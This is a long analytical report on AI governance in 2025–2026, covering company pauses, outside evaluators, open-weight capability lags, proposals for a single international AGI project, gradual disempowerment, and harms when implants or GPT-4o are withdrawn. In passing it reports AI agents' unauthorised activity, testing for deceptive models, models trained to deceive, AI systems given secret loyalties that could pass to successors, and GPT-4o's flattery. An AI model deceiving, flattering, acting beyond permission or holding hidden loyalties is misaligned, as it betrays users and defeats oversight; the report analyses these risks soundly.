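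Mathur doubts the companies' sincerity, arguing that none has followed through on its public calls for restraint. That seems too harsh after two training pauses and a shelved model, which delayed OpenAI in a very competitive market. These episodes are evidence that a developer can stop its own systems. But OpenAI also decided what counted as Critical, whether Astra had reached that level, which safeguards were good enough and when to start again.

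### Who oversees the developer

A company can easily change rules of this kind, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it removed a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Later that year it delayed its next model anyway, which was better than the new policy required. But outsiders could not have enforced the old pledge or predicted the delay.

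Outside testers are one check. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Two other safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026 and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had since repaired everything that affected the safeguards on its products, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs when they published their findings in October.

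Outside review is better than a company checking itself, since the reviewers found problems that OpenAI had missed. But they were there by invitation. They could report a weakness, but they had no power to make OpenAI fix it or to return later and check whether it had.

Embedded evaluators, who would work inside a company over a longer period, might close some of this gap. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting them in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators present during a model's training could see decisions as staff make them and check whether fixes worked. Their effectiveness will depend on what they may look at, whether they may publish what they see without the company's permission, and whether the company can remove them.

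People outside a company usually learn of an incident on its servers only when the company tells them. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since July, and has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Australia learned only after a delay that the portal of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme, had been breached. Until the people responsible for a system hear about a breach, they may not know to look for damage. A developer might delay telling them because it wants to investigate thoroughly first or because it wants to put off bad news, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

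Governments have begun to play a part, mostly through agreements with companies. On 29 September, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", while critics compared it to students marking their own homework. Amodei signed it and wrote some weeks later that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. He wants governments to require testing and audits and to be able to block the training or release of a model.

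The European Commission already has some powers of this kind. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, unlike the evaluators, can evaluate a model without the provider's invitation. It can also order the provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

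These powers, however, apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, and much of the trouble in 2026 came from models still being trained or tested in the United States. A regulator that can withdraw a finished product may have little influence over what happens during its development. Some proposals would address this by moving the most advanced work into a single international project.

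### How long the head start lasts

A developer can restrict only its own models. If someone else publishes the weights of an equally capable model, anyone can use the same abilities without access tiers, monitoring or suspensions. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove the safeguards built into such models. So the protection lasts about as long as open-weight models remain less capable than the developer's own.

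Researchers measure this lag by finding when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. For instance, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculates that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier. The table compares this estimate with others.

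| What the estimate covers | Date | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, average (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General capability, average since January (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber capability, GLM-5.2 (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber capability, GLM-5.3 (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| General capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | November 2026 | 64 days |
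| General capability, Amazon Ergo (Raschka) | December 2026 | 175 days |

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the average gap of four months in 2026 was about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap in cyber capability, which matters more for Astra and Mythos, seems wider. AISI found that it had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months measured in earlier internal evaluations. Epoch AI's later figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two used different tests, so this does not show that the gap has grown again.

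These figures may understate the lag. Raschka compares open-weight models only with publicly available closed models, and points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Models with similar benchmark scores can also differ in practice. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

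On some tasks the difference is already small. Vals, a company that evaluates AI, had models break into simulated company networks. A version of GPT-6 Sol that OpenAI offers only to approved customers achieved about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek achieved 73%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, in which the models had to get from one company's network into another's. There, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model achieved 21. But an attempt with the DeepSeek model cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for the OpenAI model.

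How much time a developer gains by restricting a model depends on how its competitors catch up. Suppose that it restricts a new ability to a few trusted users for *h* months, and that open-weight developers normally need *L* months to match what they can see. There are two extreme cases:

- Open-weight developers make progress entirely on their own. They reach the ability after *L* months, whatever the first developer does, and a long restriction gains nothing over a short one.
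- They learn only by studying or copying the closed model, for instance by training on its answers. They cannot start until the restriction ends, so they reach the ability after *h* + *L* months.

If the restriction lasts six months and the lag is four, anyone could download the ability after four months in the first case and after ten in the second. The actual delay is probably somewhere in between. OpenAI strengthened its protection against such copying with GPT-6.2, which suggests that it takes the second possibility seriously. The restriction doesn't permanently keep the ability from the public in either case. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in cyber capability, an open-weight model comparable to the Astra of September 2026 would appear in March or April 2027.

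A delay of this length can still do a lot of good, because it gives firms time to find and disclose flaws before attackers with an open-weight model do. If the 13 firms with Mythos Preview each disclosed 36 extra flaws a month, they would disclose about 1,900 more in four months and 3,300 in seven. The more cautious estimate of 40%, applied to the same base, gives roughly 600 and 1,100.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect users, however, until someone repairs it and they install the repair. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Defenders therefore need to use the head start to get repairs installed faster, as well as to find more flaws.

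Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to protect itself during the July breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. A critic in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* considers this overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Both may be right about different organisations. A technology company with its own security engineers can use a free model immediately, while a hospital may depend on suppliers who take months.

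Government checks have so far concentrated on closed models. In August, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covered certain closed frontier models but reportedly not open ones. Reviewers have some leverage over a closed model even after release because the developer can still change it, but any useful review of an open-weight model has to come before publication.

The lag also limits how long one company can pause on its own. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is about two thirds of the 64 days between Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. If a company pauses alone for much longer, others may publish what it was holding back, which gives Amodei a practical reason to want rules that bind his competitors too.

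## One central project or a personal AI for everyone

Some proposals since 2023 are more drastic than binding rules for competing developers. They would ban the most advanced AI work everywhere except in a single international laboratory. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, instead wants to give everyone a personal superintelligent assistant and let them decide how to use it.

### One laboratory for the whole world

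*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would make cloud providers block any training run above a set computing limit, for which the paper suggests 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Narrow AI, such as programs that read medical images, could continue as before.

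The limit applies to computing because chips are physical objects that governments can count. The paper quotes an estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, perhaps only 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model. As chips became cheaper, members would have to register them and stop exports of chips and chip-making equipment to states that refused to join or broke the rules.

The laboratory would have no connection to the internet. Staff would work in separate groups, accept monitoring of their private lives and face prison for leaking secrets. They would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, look for designs they could prove safe, and slowly make these more capable. They would stop whenever the proof failed. Members would share the benefits, at first scientific advances such as new medicines and later the profits from general-purpose systems. *Taking control* (2023) also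 gives the consortium the job of preventing anyone else from developing advanced AI illegally.

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that checks on finished models come too late, because a model may become dangerous during training. The incidents during training and testing in 2026 support this point. But they admit there is little empirical evidence for safer designs, and they leave aside whether governments would agree to the plan.

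The limit would also have to keep falling. Suppose better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. To keep out the same models, the limit would have to drop from 10²⁴ to about 3 × 10²² operations in five years, and many more organisations could afford a run of that size. The plan is also dated because anyone can now download models far more capable than GPT-4, and a ban on new training could not remove them from circulation.

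The paper cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep its secrets. The project is a poor precedent because Soviet spies inside it passed on designs for the bomb, a theft very similar to stealing model weights.

### Zuckerberg's letter

In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was in sight and that the open question was what people would use it for. He accused others in the industry of wanting to direct it centrally to automate all valuable work, leaving humanity to live on "a dole of its output". He would rather give each person an AI that knows them deeply and helps with their goals, from creating things to being a better friend. He argued that progress has always come from people pursuing their individual aspirations.

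He expects people to use this AI mainly through personal devices such as glasses, which would capture what the wearer sees and hears, and interact with them throughout the day. The proposal is therefore a form of integration that would couple people very closely with AI without surgery.

Zuckerberg and the consortium's supporters disagree less directly than it seems. He objects to others deciding what AI is for, while they want to restrict who may build it. One laboratory could in principle train the models and let many companies sell personal versions. The two sides differ more in what they leave out. Zuckerberg mentioned "novel safety concerns" but did not explain how anyone would stop a personal superintelligence that went wrong, and the consortium paper says almost nothing about how ordinary people would use AI or influence its development.

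### Accidents, races and theft

One argument for a single project is that it leaves fewer chances to lose control of a dangerous AI. If each of five projects independently has a 5% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With one equally careful project, the chance would be 5%, and overseers would have only one place to watch and, if necessary, shut down. These percentages are invented, and a single project might be more careless because nobody outside could compete with it or check its work. But in this example, five projects would be safer only if the single project's risk exceeded 23%.

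*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project* (2024), a Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, considers a smaller version of the idea, in which the United States and its allies would merge their projects and China would stay outside. Rival projects have a reason to hurry and neglect safety. A single project could more easily slow down between human-level and superintelligent AI, when safety work would be especially valuable.

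The gain from having a single project may be smaller than it looks, because governments could regulate competing projects instead, and teams within a single project might still race each other. Competition also improves safety in some ways, since companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible.

Centralising could ease the race with China or intensify it. If the western project pooled its chips and moved further ahead, it could slow down later without losing its lead. But China might respond by merging its own projects and speeding up, and a government that had centralised AI to beat China would find it politically hard to pause. The global consortium would avoid this problem if China joined, but that is a big assumption.

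It is just as uncertain whether a single project would be more secure than several. It would have fewer systems to defend and could probably get a government's best protection. But it would also be the most valuable target in the world, so attackers would try harder and perhaps earlier. Hadshar and Davidson add that a very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones combined.

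### What a single project could do with its power

More projects mean a greater chance that a careless one causes an accident, but also a greater chance that one is able and willing to check a rival's power. Hadshar and Davidson expect that a single western project would have more resources than any of several rivals would, and no competitor with the expertise to expose its wrongdoing. Without competition for customers, it would have less reason to offer its best systems to the public. It would probably also work more closely with the government, because a president could give more attention to a single project.

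The designers of a central project could try to prevent abuse, for instance by letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, or by forbidding the project to pay for political lobbying. These safeguards would be easier to undo than competition, which forces companies to offer useful products to survive. A monopoly would have to share its models only while a policy required it.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes the worst outcome. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse orders. If AI could replace these people, a small group might seize power without their support. The report identifies three dangers:

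- Leaders could acquire AI systems that obey them personally, such as military robots that follow a president's orders even when the orders are illegal.
- The head of an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty. If these systems then built the next generation, they could pass the loyalty on until it reached the army.
- A few people could keep the strongest abilities in hacking, strategy and weapons design for themselves.

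A single project makes all of this easier, particularly because outsiders would lack AI capable of detecting a hidden loyalty. In its report, Forethought still sees a serious risk with several projects. It advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks, to buy military AI from several providers, and to make sure no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

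The report depends on forecasts of AI much more capable than in 2025, and most of the routes to a coup it describes also require autonomous military systems. Developers had already trained models to deceive users about their intentions, but the report called the deception basic and easy to discover. The report gives reason to take the danger seriously but little evidence of how likely a coup would be.

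One advantage of an international consortium over a national project is that no single president would command it. But it would have no outside rival. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI then improved fast enough. A legal monopoly would make that outcome more likely, even if nobody planned it.

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, though they call the question very unclear and think how well a project is run matters more than how many projects there are. Their guess depends partly on their view that the chance of doom from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who thinks it is much higher could accept most of their argument about power and still prefer a single laboratory.

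### Surveillance and the freedom to merge

In *Humanity's Next Leap*, an early 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball objects to what governments would have to do to enforce any hard limit on AI. Because anyone can copy software endlessly at no cost, he argues, governments would have to be ready to use violence anywhere in the world to control its distribution, or else destroy all AI data centres or put them under a global institution. Ball thinks this would take unprecedented surveillance and coercion. He also sees no evidence that any government knows what limits to impose or when.

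The consortium's supporters can partly answer Ball's objection. They would restrict training, which takes large data centres, and cloud providers already track how much computing their customers use, so nobody would have to search private laptops at first. The objection becomes stronger as the limit on computing falls and smaller machines become capable of forbidden training. It would apply fully if governments decided to suppress weights that people have already downloaded.

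Ball expects people to need a closer connection with AI just to cope with the information and complexity it creates. He compares AI with writing, which changed how people think without any device in their heads, and he accepts that a better user interface might be enough. If it isn't, he would start with wearable devices, such as earphones that record brain activity. He believes each person has a right to decide whether and how to merge, with as little government interference as possible.

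He worries most that people may be unable to refuse to merge. Those who merge are likely to outcompete those who don't, and he doubts that markets alone would protect the people who refuse. He concludes that governments will have to protect them in the long term.

This admission weakens his case. If one worker loses a job because another chose to merge, merging is no longer a purely personal matter. Protecting people who refuse might mean reserving jobs for them or limiting what merged people may do. Officials would then have to know who had merged, which would bring back some of the surveillance that Ball wanted to avoid.

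Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, came to favour merging for a different reason. ForkLog reports that he wants people to be more than pets in a superintelligent future. An AI that ruled the world might feed and protect everyone but leave them no important decisions. In an essay on his version of techno-optimism, Buterin considered a multinational AI consortium and a "polytheistic" world of many AIs, but leaned towards collaboration between people and AI, according to Blockchain News.

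Buterin would start with brain interfaces, which he expects to shorten the exchange between person and computer from seconds to milliseconds and make asking for help easier. Later steps might include biological enhancement and uploading. The plan fits his wider preference for technologies that help people defend themselves without relying on a central authority. In 2026 he was still arguing that AI should increase human freedom and not push people into retirement.

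The worry about becoming pets is a good objection to even a kind ruling AI, but a weaker one to the consortium, which people would run, at least at first. A brain interface may not solve the problem. If Zheng and Meister are right about how slowly people make choices, a merged person could depend on the AI nearly as much as a pet depends on its owner.

A single ruling AI may also be the less likely danger. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks a world of many competing and cooperating AIs is more likely, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware takes time to expand, and leading developers are closely matched. But such a world would not necessarily give each person their own AI, since a handful of companies could own all of them.

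### A personal AI on a company's servers

Zuckerberg promised to put power in people's hands, but in the same letter he promised "massive infrastructure" and products for billions of people. If Meta ran the AI on that infrastructure, the glasses would tie their users closely to a remote, centralised system. Users could ask for what they wanted, but Meta would choose which model answered and what to train it to favour. The glasses would also record the wearer's friends and colleagues, who may not have agreed to this.

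Even slight influence adds up at this scale. If a billion people each made ten decisions a day with help from the same AI, and the company changed one decision in a thousand, it would change 10 million decisions a day. Few users would notice from their own experience. The company might only want to sell more advertising. A secret loyalty of the kind described in the report on coups would be much worse, and glasses that people wore all day would be a very good way to spread it.

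Competition could limit this power. A user who distrusted one company could buy glasses from another, if there were several to choose from and switching did not mean starting again with an AI that knew nothing about them. Forethought's report on coups predicts that the number of leading developers will shrink as training becomes more expensive, so this protection may weaken.

Running an open-weight model at home would take more control away from the company. Ball wants strong property rights for people's computing tools, which would help protect this option. But home computers can run only smaller models, and a loyalty hidden during training would remain after the download, although outside researchers would have a better chance of finding it.

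Misuse is the greater problem. If a billion people had a superintelligent model without working safeguards and one in a million wanted to cause a catastrophe, there would be a thousand such people. Forethought's report makes the opposite point about coups, arguing that people could keep each other in check if everyone had the same abilities. Both can be true, because one army of drones can stop another, but a million well-meaning users might be unable to stop one person from releasing a new virus.

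Zuckerberg seems to have accepted part of this argument. He wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* (Nolan, 2025) called this a shift that might mean fewer open releases. He did not say in the letter which models Meta would hold back, so the company could publish small models and keep the strongest on its own servers. Each person would then have their own assistant, but Meta would control the superintelligence.

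Some compromises fall between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leading project to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. This would limit the project's lead without releasing its most dangerous system. An assistant could also keep its memories of the user on the user's own device and send only difficult requests to a larger model. The company would learn less about the user, but it would still control the model that handled the hardest requests.

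### Losing influence without a takeover

Even if every personal AI did exactly what its user asked and nobody attempted a coup, people might still lose control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they need them. Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. States need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff offices. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote or go on strike, and also without trying, because the systems depend on them.

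AI could remove that need. A strike does little harm to an employer whose workers are AI systems. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, much as some governments funded by oil revenue pay little attention to their citizens. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may be slower than its rivals and lose to them, and a country may face the same pressure from other countries. Companies that profit from replacing people can then use their money to influence politics and culture.

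The loss could be hard to notice while people were getting richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which 60 go to workers. AI then makes the economy ten times as large, and workers' income doubles to 120. Their share has still fallen from 60% to 12%, so producers as a whole have much less reason to make what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their more extreme scenario, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people can no longer afford necessities.

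Personal AI does not prevent this, since an employer who can use an AI directly gains little from hiring a person who uses one. It may even speed this up. Ball imagines everyone heading an organisation of a thousand or more AI workers. Someone who insisted on understanding everything those workers did would probably lose business to someone who approved it all, so competition would reward absorption. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that people may be unable to take part in some areas of culture without AI, just as they need lawyers to deal with the legal system. That gives Ball another reason to fear that people won't be able to opt out.

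The consortium has the same weakness in a different form. It would divide the profits of advanced AI among its member states, which could then support people who no longer earned a living. Citizens would depend on their governments, but not the reverse. Zuckerberg's complaint about a dole therefore has some force, although he doesn't explain in his letter how people with personal AIs would avoid needing one.

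The argument has weak points. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. War, a chip shortage or public resistance could interrupt that progress and give people time to react, though the pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks. The comparison with oil states is also incomplete. Norway depends partly on oil and remains a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before it found oil. Institutions that people protect early enough may survive for some time after the economic need for citizens weakens.

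People might also keep their influence by owning AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues accept that shares or a basic income could keep people comfortable, but doubt that comfort would give people a say in economic decisions. Shareholders can at least vote, so widespread ownership seems better than a payment that a government can cut, though it helps less if shareholders let an AI vote for them.

So far this is mostly reasoning about incentives. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring, among other things, AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make. Such figures would help show whether people are losing influence or only changing jobs. The figures would not provide a remedy, and the researchers say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for one.

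### International projects in 2026

Some researchers who distrust a single national project have asked what a better international one would look like. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (January 2026) collects papers on how desirable such a project would be and on the best version that governments might accept. In one of them, *An international project to develop AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill sets out his preferred design and drafts a treaty in plain English.

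One model for such a project is Intelsat, the American-led organisation that built a global network of communications satellites from the 1960s. In a Forethought podcast, Hadshar discusses treating AGI similarly, as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a science project, and looks for voting rules that could make a US-led coalition workable. A project that sold services could reach far more people than the sealed laboratory of 2023, but it would protect them less from one another, and they would still depend on whoever held the most votes.

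Forethought describes most of the series as work in progress and says it does not currently plan to continue this line of research. The leaders of the companies that paused in 2026 asked for outside evaluators and binding rules, which would leave their companies separate. Detailed designs for merging every advanced project into one still exist, but the best-known developers are asking for something much weaker.

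## Losing an implant or a chatbot

People who rely on a personal AI or an implant also depend on whoever maintains it, and they find out how much when the maintainer stops supporting it. This has happened to people with an implant that warned them of epileptic seizures, to blind people with an artificial retina, and to users of OpenAI's model GPT-4o.

### The NeuroVista seizure warning

NeuroVista, a Seattle company, developed a brain implant to predict seizures. *Prediction of seizure likelihood with a long-term, implanted seizure advisory system* (Cook, O'Brien and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial of the implant at three centres in Melbourne. The participants were adults who had two to 12 disabling seizures a month and whose epilepsy did not respond to drugs. Surgeons gave 15 of them the implant. Electrodes on the surface of the brain sent recordings by wire to a unit in the chest, which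 passed them wirelessly to a handheld device.

At first the system only recorded, while computers in a laboratory identified the patterns that came before each patient's seizures. HealthDay's *Implanted Device Accurately Predicts Seizure Onset* reports that patients began receiving warnings only if the system's high-risk warnings caught at least 65% of their seizures. These patients then got a red light and a beep when a seizure was likely.

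Ten patients completed the trial, and the device worked remarkably well for three of them, according to *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, a New Yorker article. Cook and colleagues found no significant change in their measures of clinical effectiveness four months after implantation. That may have been too early to see one, because the recordings took about two months to settle after surgery. Still, the trial provided stronger evidence that seizures can be predicted than that predicting them improves patients' health.

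Rita Leggett, one of the three, received the implant at 49. She had been having about one seizure a week since she was 18. The first warning came while she was at the hairdresser and gave her time to get home and into bed. After that she took medication whenever the red light came on, and had no seizures. She told the New Yorker that she and the device "became one".

NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013, after spending $70 million on the technology and the trial. Leggett's doctors let her keep the implant for as long as they could. But if the battery ran down, a lead broke or the site became infected, there would be no company to help. Leggett tried to buy the device and offered to remortgage her house, according to an MIT Technology Review article quoted in jmason.ie's *A brain implant changed her life* (2024). Even if she had owned it, she would still have needed engineers and spare parts.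 Surgeons took it out against her wishes. Six years later, she began to cry when the New Yorker's reporter asked about it.

Other patients felt differently. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the 15. Four said the implant had given them more confidence or control, including Patient 6, who appears to be Leggett. One ignored its signals. Patient 3 had never thought of herself as epileptic. Her device was always beeping and red, which made her feel she had no control, and she became depressed. The New Yorker tells a very similar story about Hannah Galvin, whose device correctly predicted as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day. Galvin was enormously relieved when surgeons removed it.

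Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, report interviews with one patient, Leggett, over six years. They found that she felt more able to act with the implant and suffered lasting trauma after losing it. They believe this is the first reported case of its kind, and that removing the implant may have infringed her rights by taking away abilities she had gained only through it.

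A single case can show that such harm is possible, but not how common it is. Leggett was among the few patients for whom the implant worked best. Frederic Gilbert, the philosopher who interviewed her, first contacted her two years after the removal, so she was describing life with the device from memory. Losing a part of herself is also hard to separate from losing protection against seizures. Someone who lost the only drug that worked might grieve just as much without ever having felt that it was part of her. This distinction may not matter much for deciding what NeuroVista owed her, since either loss was serious.

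### The Argus II retinal implant

The Argus II implant stayed in its users' eyes after its maker, Second Sight, abandoned it. More than 350 people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease of the retina, received one, according to *Advances in artificial vision systems*. A camera on a pair of glasses sent pictures to a processor on the user's belt, which sent instructions back to the glasses. A coil in the glasses then transmitted the instructions by radio to electrodes on the retina.

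*Visual–tactile shape perception in Argus II Participants* gives the implant's resolution as 6 by 10 pixels. Users saw patterns of light and dark and remained legally blind, but one user could make out the stripes of a pedestrian crossing. *Effects of the Argus II Retinal Prosthesis System* describes an assessment of 35 tasks, in which users on average found 24 easier with the device switched on and two harder.

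*Brain-computer interface commercialization* reports that Second Sight, after years of financial trouble, began phasing out its Argus II eye implant in 2019 and stopped all technical support in 2020, which left some users blind again. The company had moved on to Orion, a brain implant. *An update on visual prosthesis* notes that Orion was still in development and that Argus II users whose devices malfunctioned could get only minimal repairs or upgrades.

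In a trial with 30 participants, two implants failed within five years, both because the radio link between the glasses and the implant gradually stopped working. At the same rate, about 23 of the 350 recipients would lose their artificial vision within five years of surgery. The true number could easily be higher, because the implant is useless without the glasses, cable and belt unit, which can also break.

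*The cost-effectiveness of the Argus II retinal prosthesis in Retinitis Pigmentosa patients* modelled costs and benefits over 25 years and assumed that users would get software updates, training and rehabilitation. That support ended nine years after the implant was approved in Europe.

Upgrading an implant is also harder than upgrading most technology. In IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A*, the researcher Anders Sandberg points out that getting a better brain implant means going to hospital, where surgeons must first take something out, rather than going to a shop as people do for a better phone. Argus II users did not yet have a better device to switch to.

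### GPT-4o

OpenAI was able to remove GPT-4o from everyone's account in a day. The model launched in May 2024 and was the default in ChatGPT for 451 days. When GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, users could no longer choose the old model. Many protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored it for paying users.

According to Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, OpenAI then confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT might switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. Developers could still use a version from November 2024, but OpenAI offered no permanent copy of the later version, which ChatGPT users knew best.

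OpenAI had some safety reasons for preferring the newer model. In April 2025 it had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, and it said that GPT-5 improved on earlier models partly by reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". Users who objected to GPT-4o's retirement often valued the same warmth that worried the company.

Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. About 23,000 of them gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and some gave two. Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship appeared in 37% of these, the model's way of responding in 31%, users' rights in 29% and the lack of an equivalent replacement in 28%. Another 11% mentioned personal help or a history of working together. Only 2.3% of all the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives to it.

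*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of attachment, such as companionship, in 27% of 1,482 posts. About 6% showed both attachment and practical dependence. One user called losing the model without notice "a huge blow to business". A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared the old model to "a friend of my heart" and had cried all morning.

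Researchers disagree about what these reactions mean. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that earlier research supports reading the protest as grief rather than a rational assessment of lost abilities. According to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, people who had carefully tuned the model for their work were responding rationally when they complained about losing it. Both descriptions probably fit some users, but the reasons in Wu's posts are spread too evenly for either to explain the whole protest.

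These figures don't show how many ChatGPT users missed GPT-4o. Wu's posts came from only 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each, and people who use a protest hashtag are likely to be the most upset. Wu had another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, classify the posts, so any classification errors would affect the percentages.

### What users could keep

The companies made all three decisions, and users had very different options afterwards.

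| | NeuroVista implant | Argus II | GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why it ended | The company ran out of money | The maker was in financial trouble and turned to another product | OpenAI replaced it with newer models |
| Warning | Leggett's neurologist told her, and her doctors delayed the removal | Phase-out from 2019, end of support in 2020 | None the first time, according to users, and about two weeks the second |
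| Could users keep it? | No | Yes, while it worked | No |
| Repair or replacement | None that worked as well for Leggett | Minimal repairs | Newer models |

GPT-4o's users had the least control over the system but the best substitutes. Argus II users kept their hardware but lost the help they needed to keep it working. A modern brain implant can combine these problems. Arbaugh's implant recovered its speed after Neuralink rewrote the software, but a company that maintains a decoder remotely can also stop maintaining it while the electrodes are still in someone's head.

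Much of the loss was the time people and the system had spent adapting to each other. NeuroVista's computers had to record about six of Leggett's typical seizures before engineers could fine-tune her warnings. Some GPT-4o users had spent months learning how to get what they wanted from the model. A replacement that is better on average can therefore be worse for a particular person, at least until the two have adapted.

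### When people lose the skill as well

Leggett and the Argus II users lost help with something they could not do unaided. People who use a machine for work they can already do might be worse off after losing it than before they started using it, because they have stopped practising.

Suppose that someone's success rate is *b* before using a machine, *w* with it and *a* after losing it. The drop when the machine goes away is

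*w* − *a* = (*w* − *b*) + (*b* − *a*),

where *w* − *b* is the help the machine gave and *b* − *a* is the skill the person lost while using it. A user who compares only the last day with the machine and the first day without it sees the total and cannot tell the two apart.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before and after their four Polish centres introduced such a system.

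The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The difference is 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. If the two groups of patients were alike, doctors missed every adenoma in about 60 more patients per 1,000. The decline remained when the researchers allowed for other factors.

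The review calls this an early signal. Nobody assigned patients or periods at random, so the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the season or some other change may have affected the results. The doctors were also still using AI for other patients, so the study doesn't show how they would perform if they lost it altogether.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a complete withdrawal. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it and then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

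| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found growths 3.2 points less often after losing the AI. By the formula above, they lost 7.6 points of help but seemed to gain 4.4 points of skill. This gain disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors didn't change significantly. Of the 13 doctors, six did worse at the end than at the beginning, five did better and two stayed about the same.

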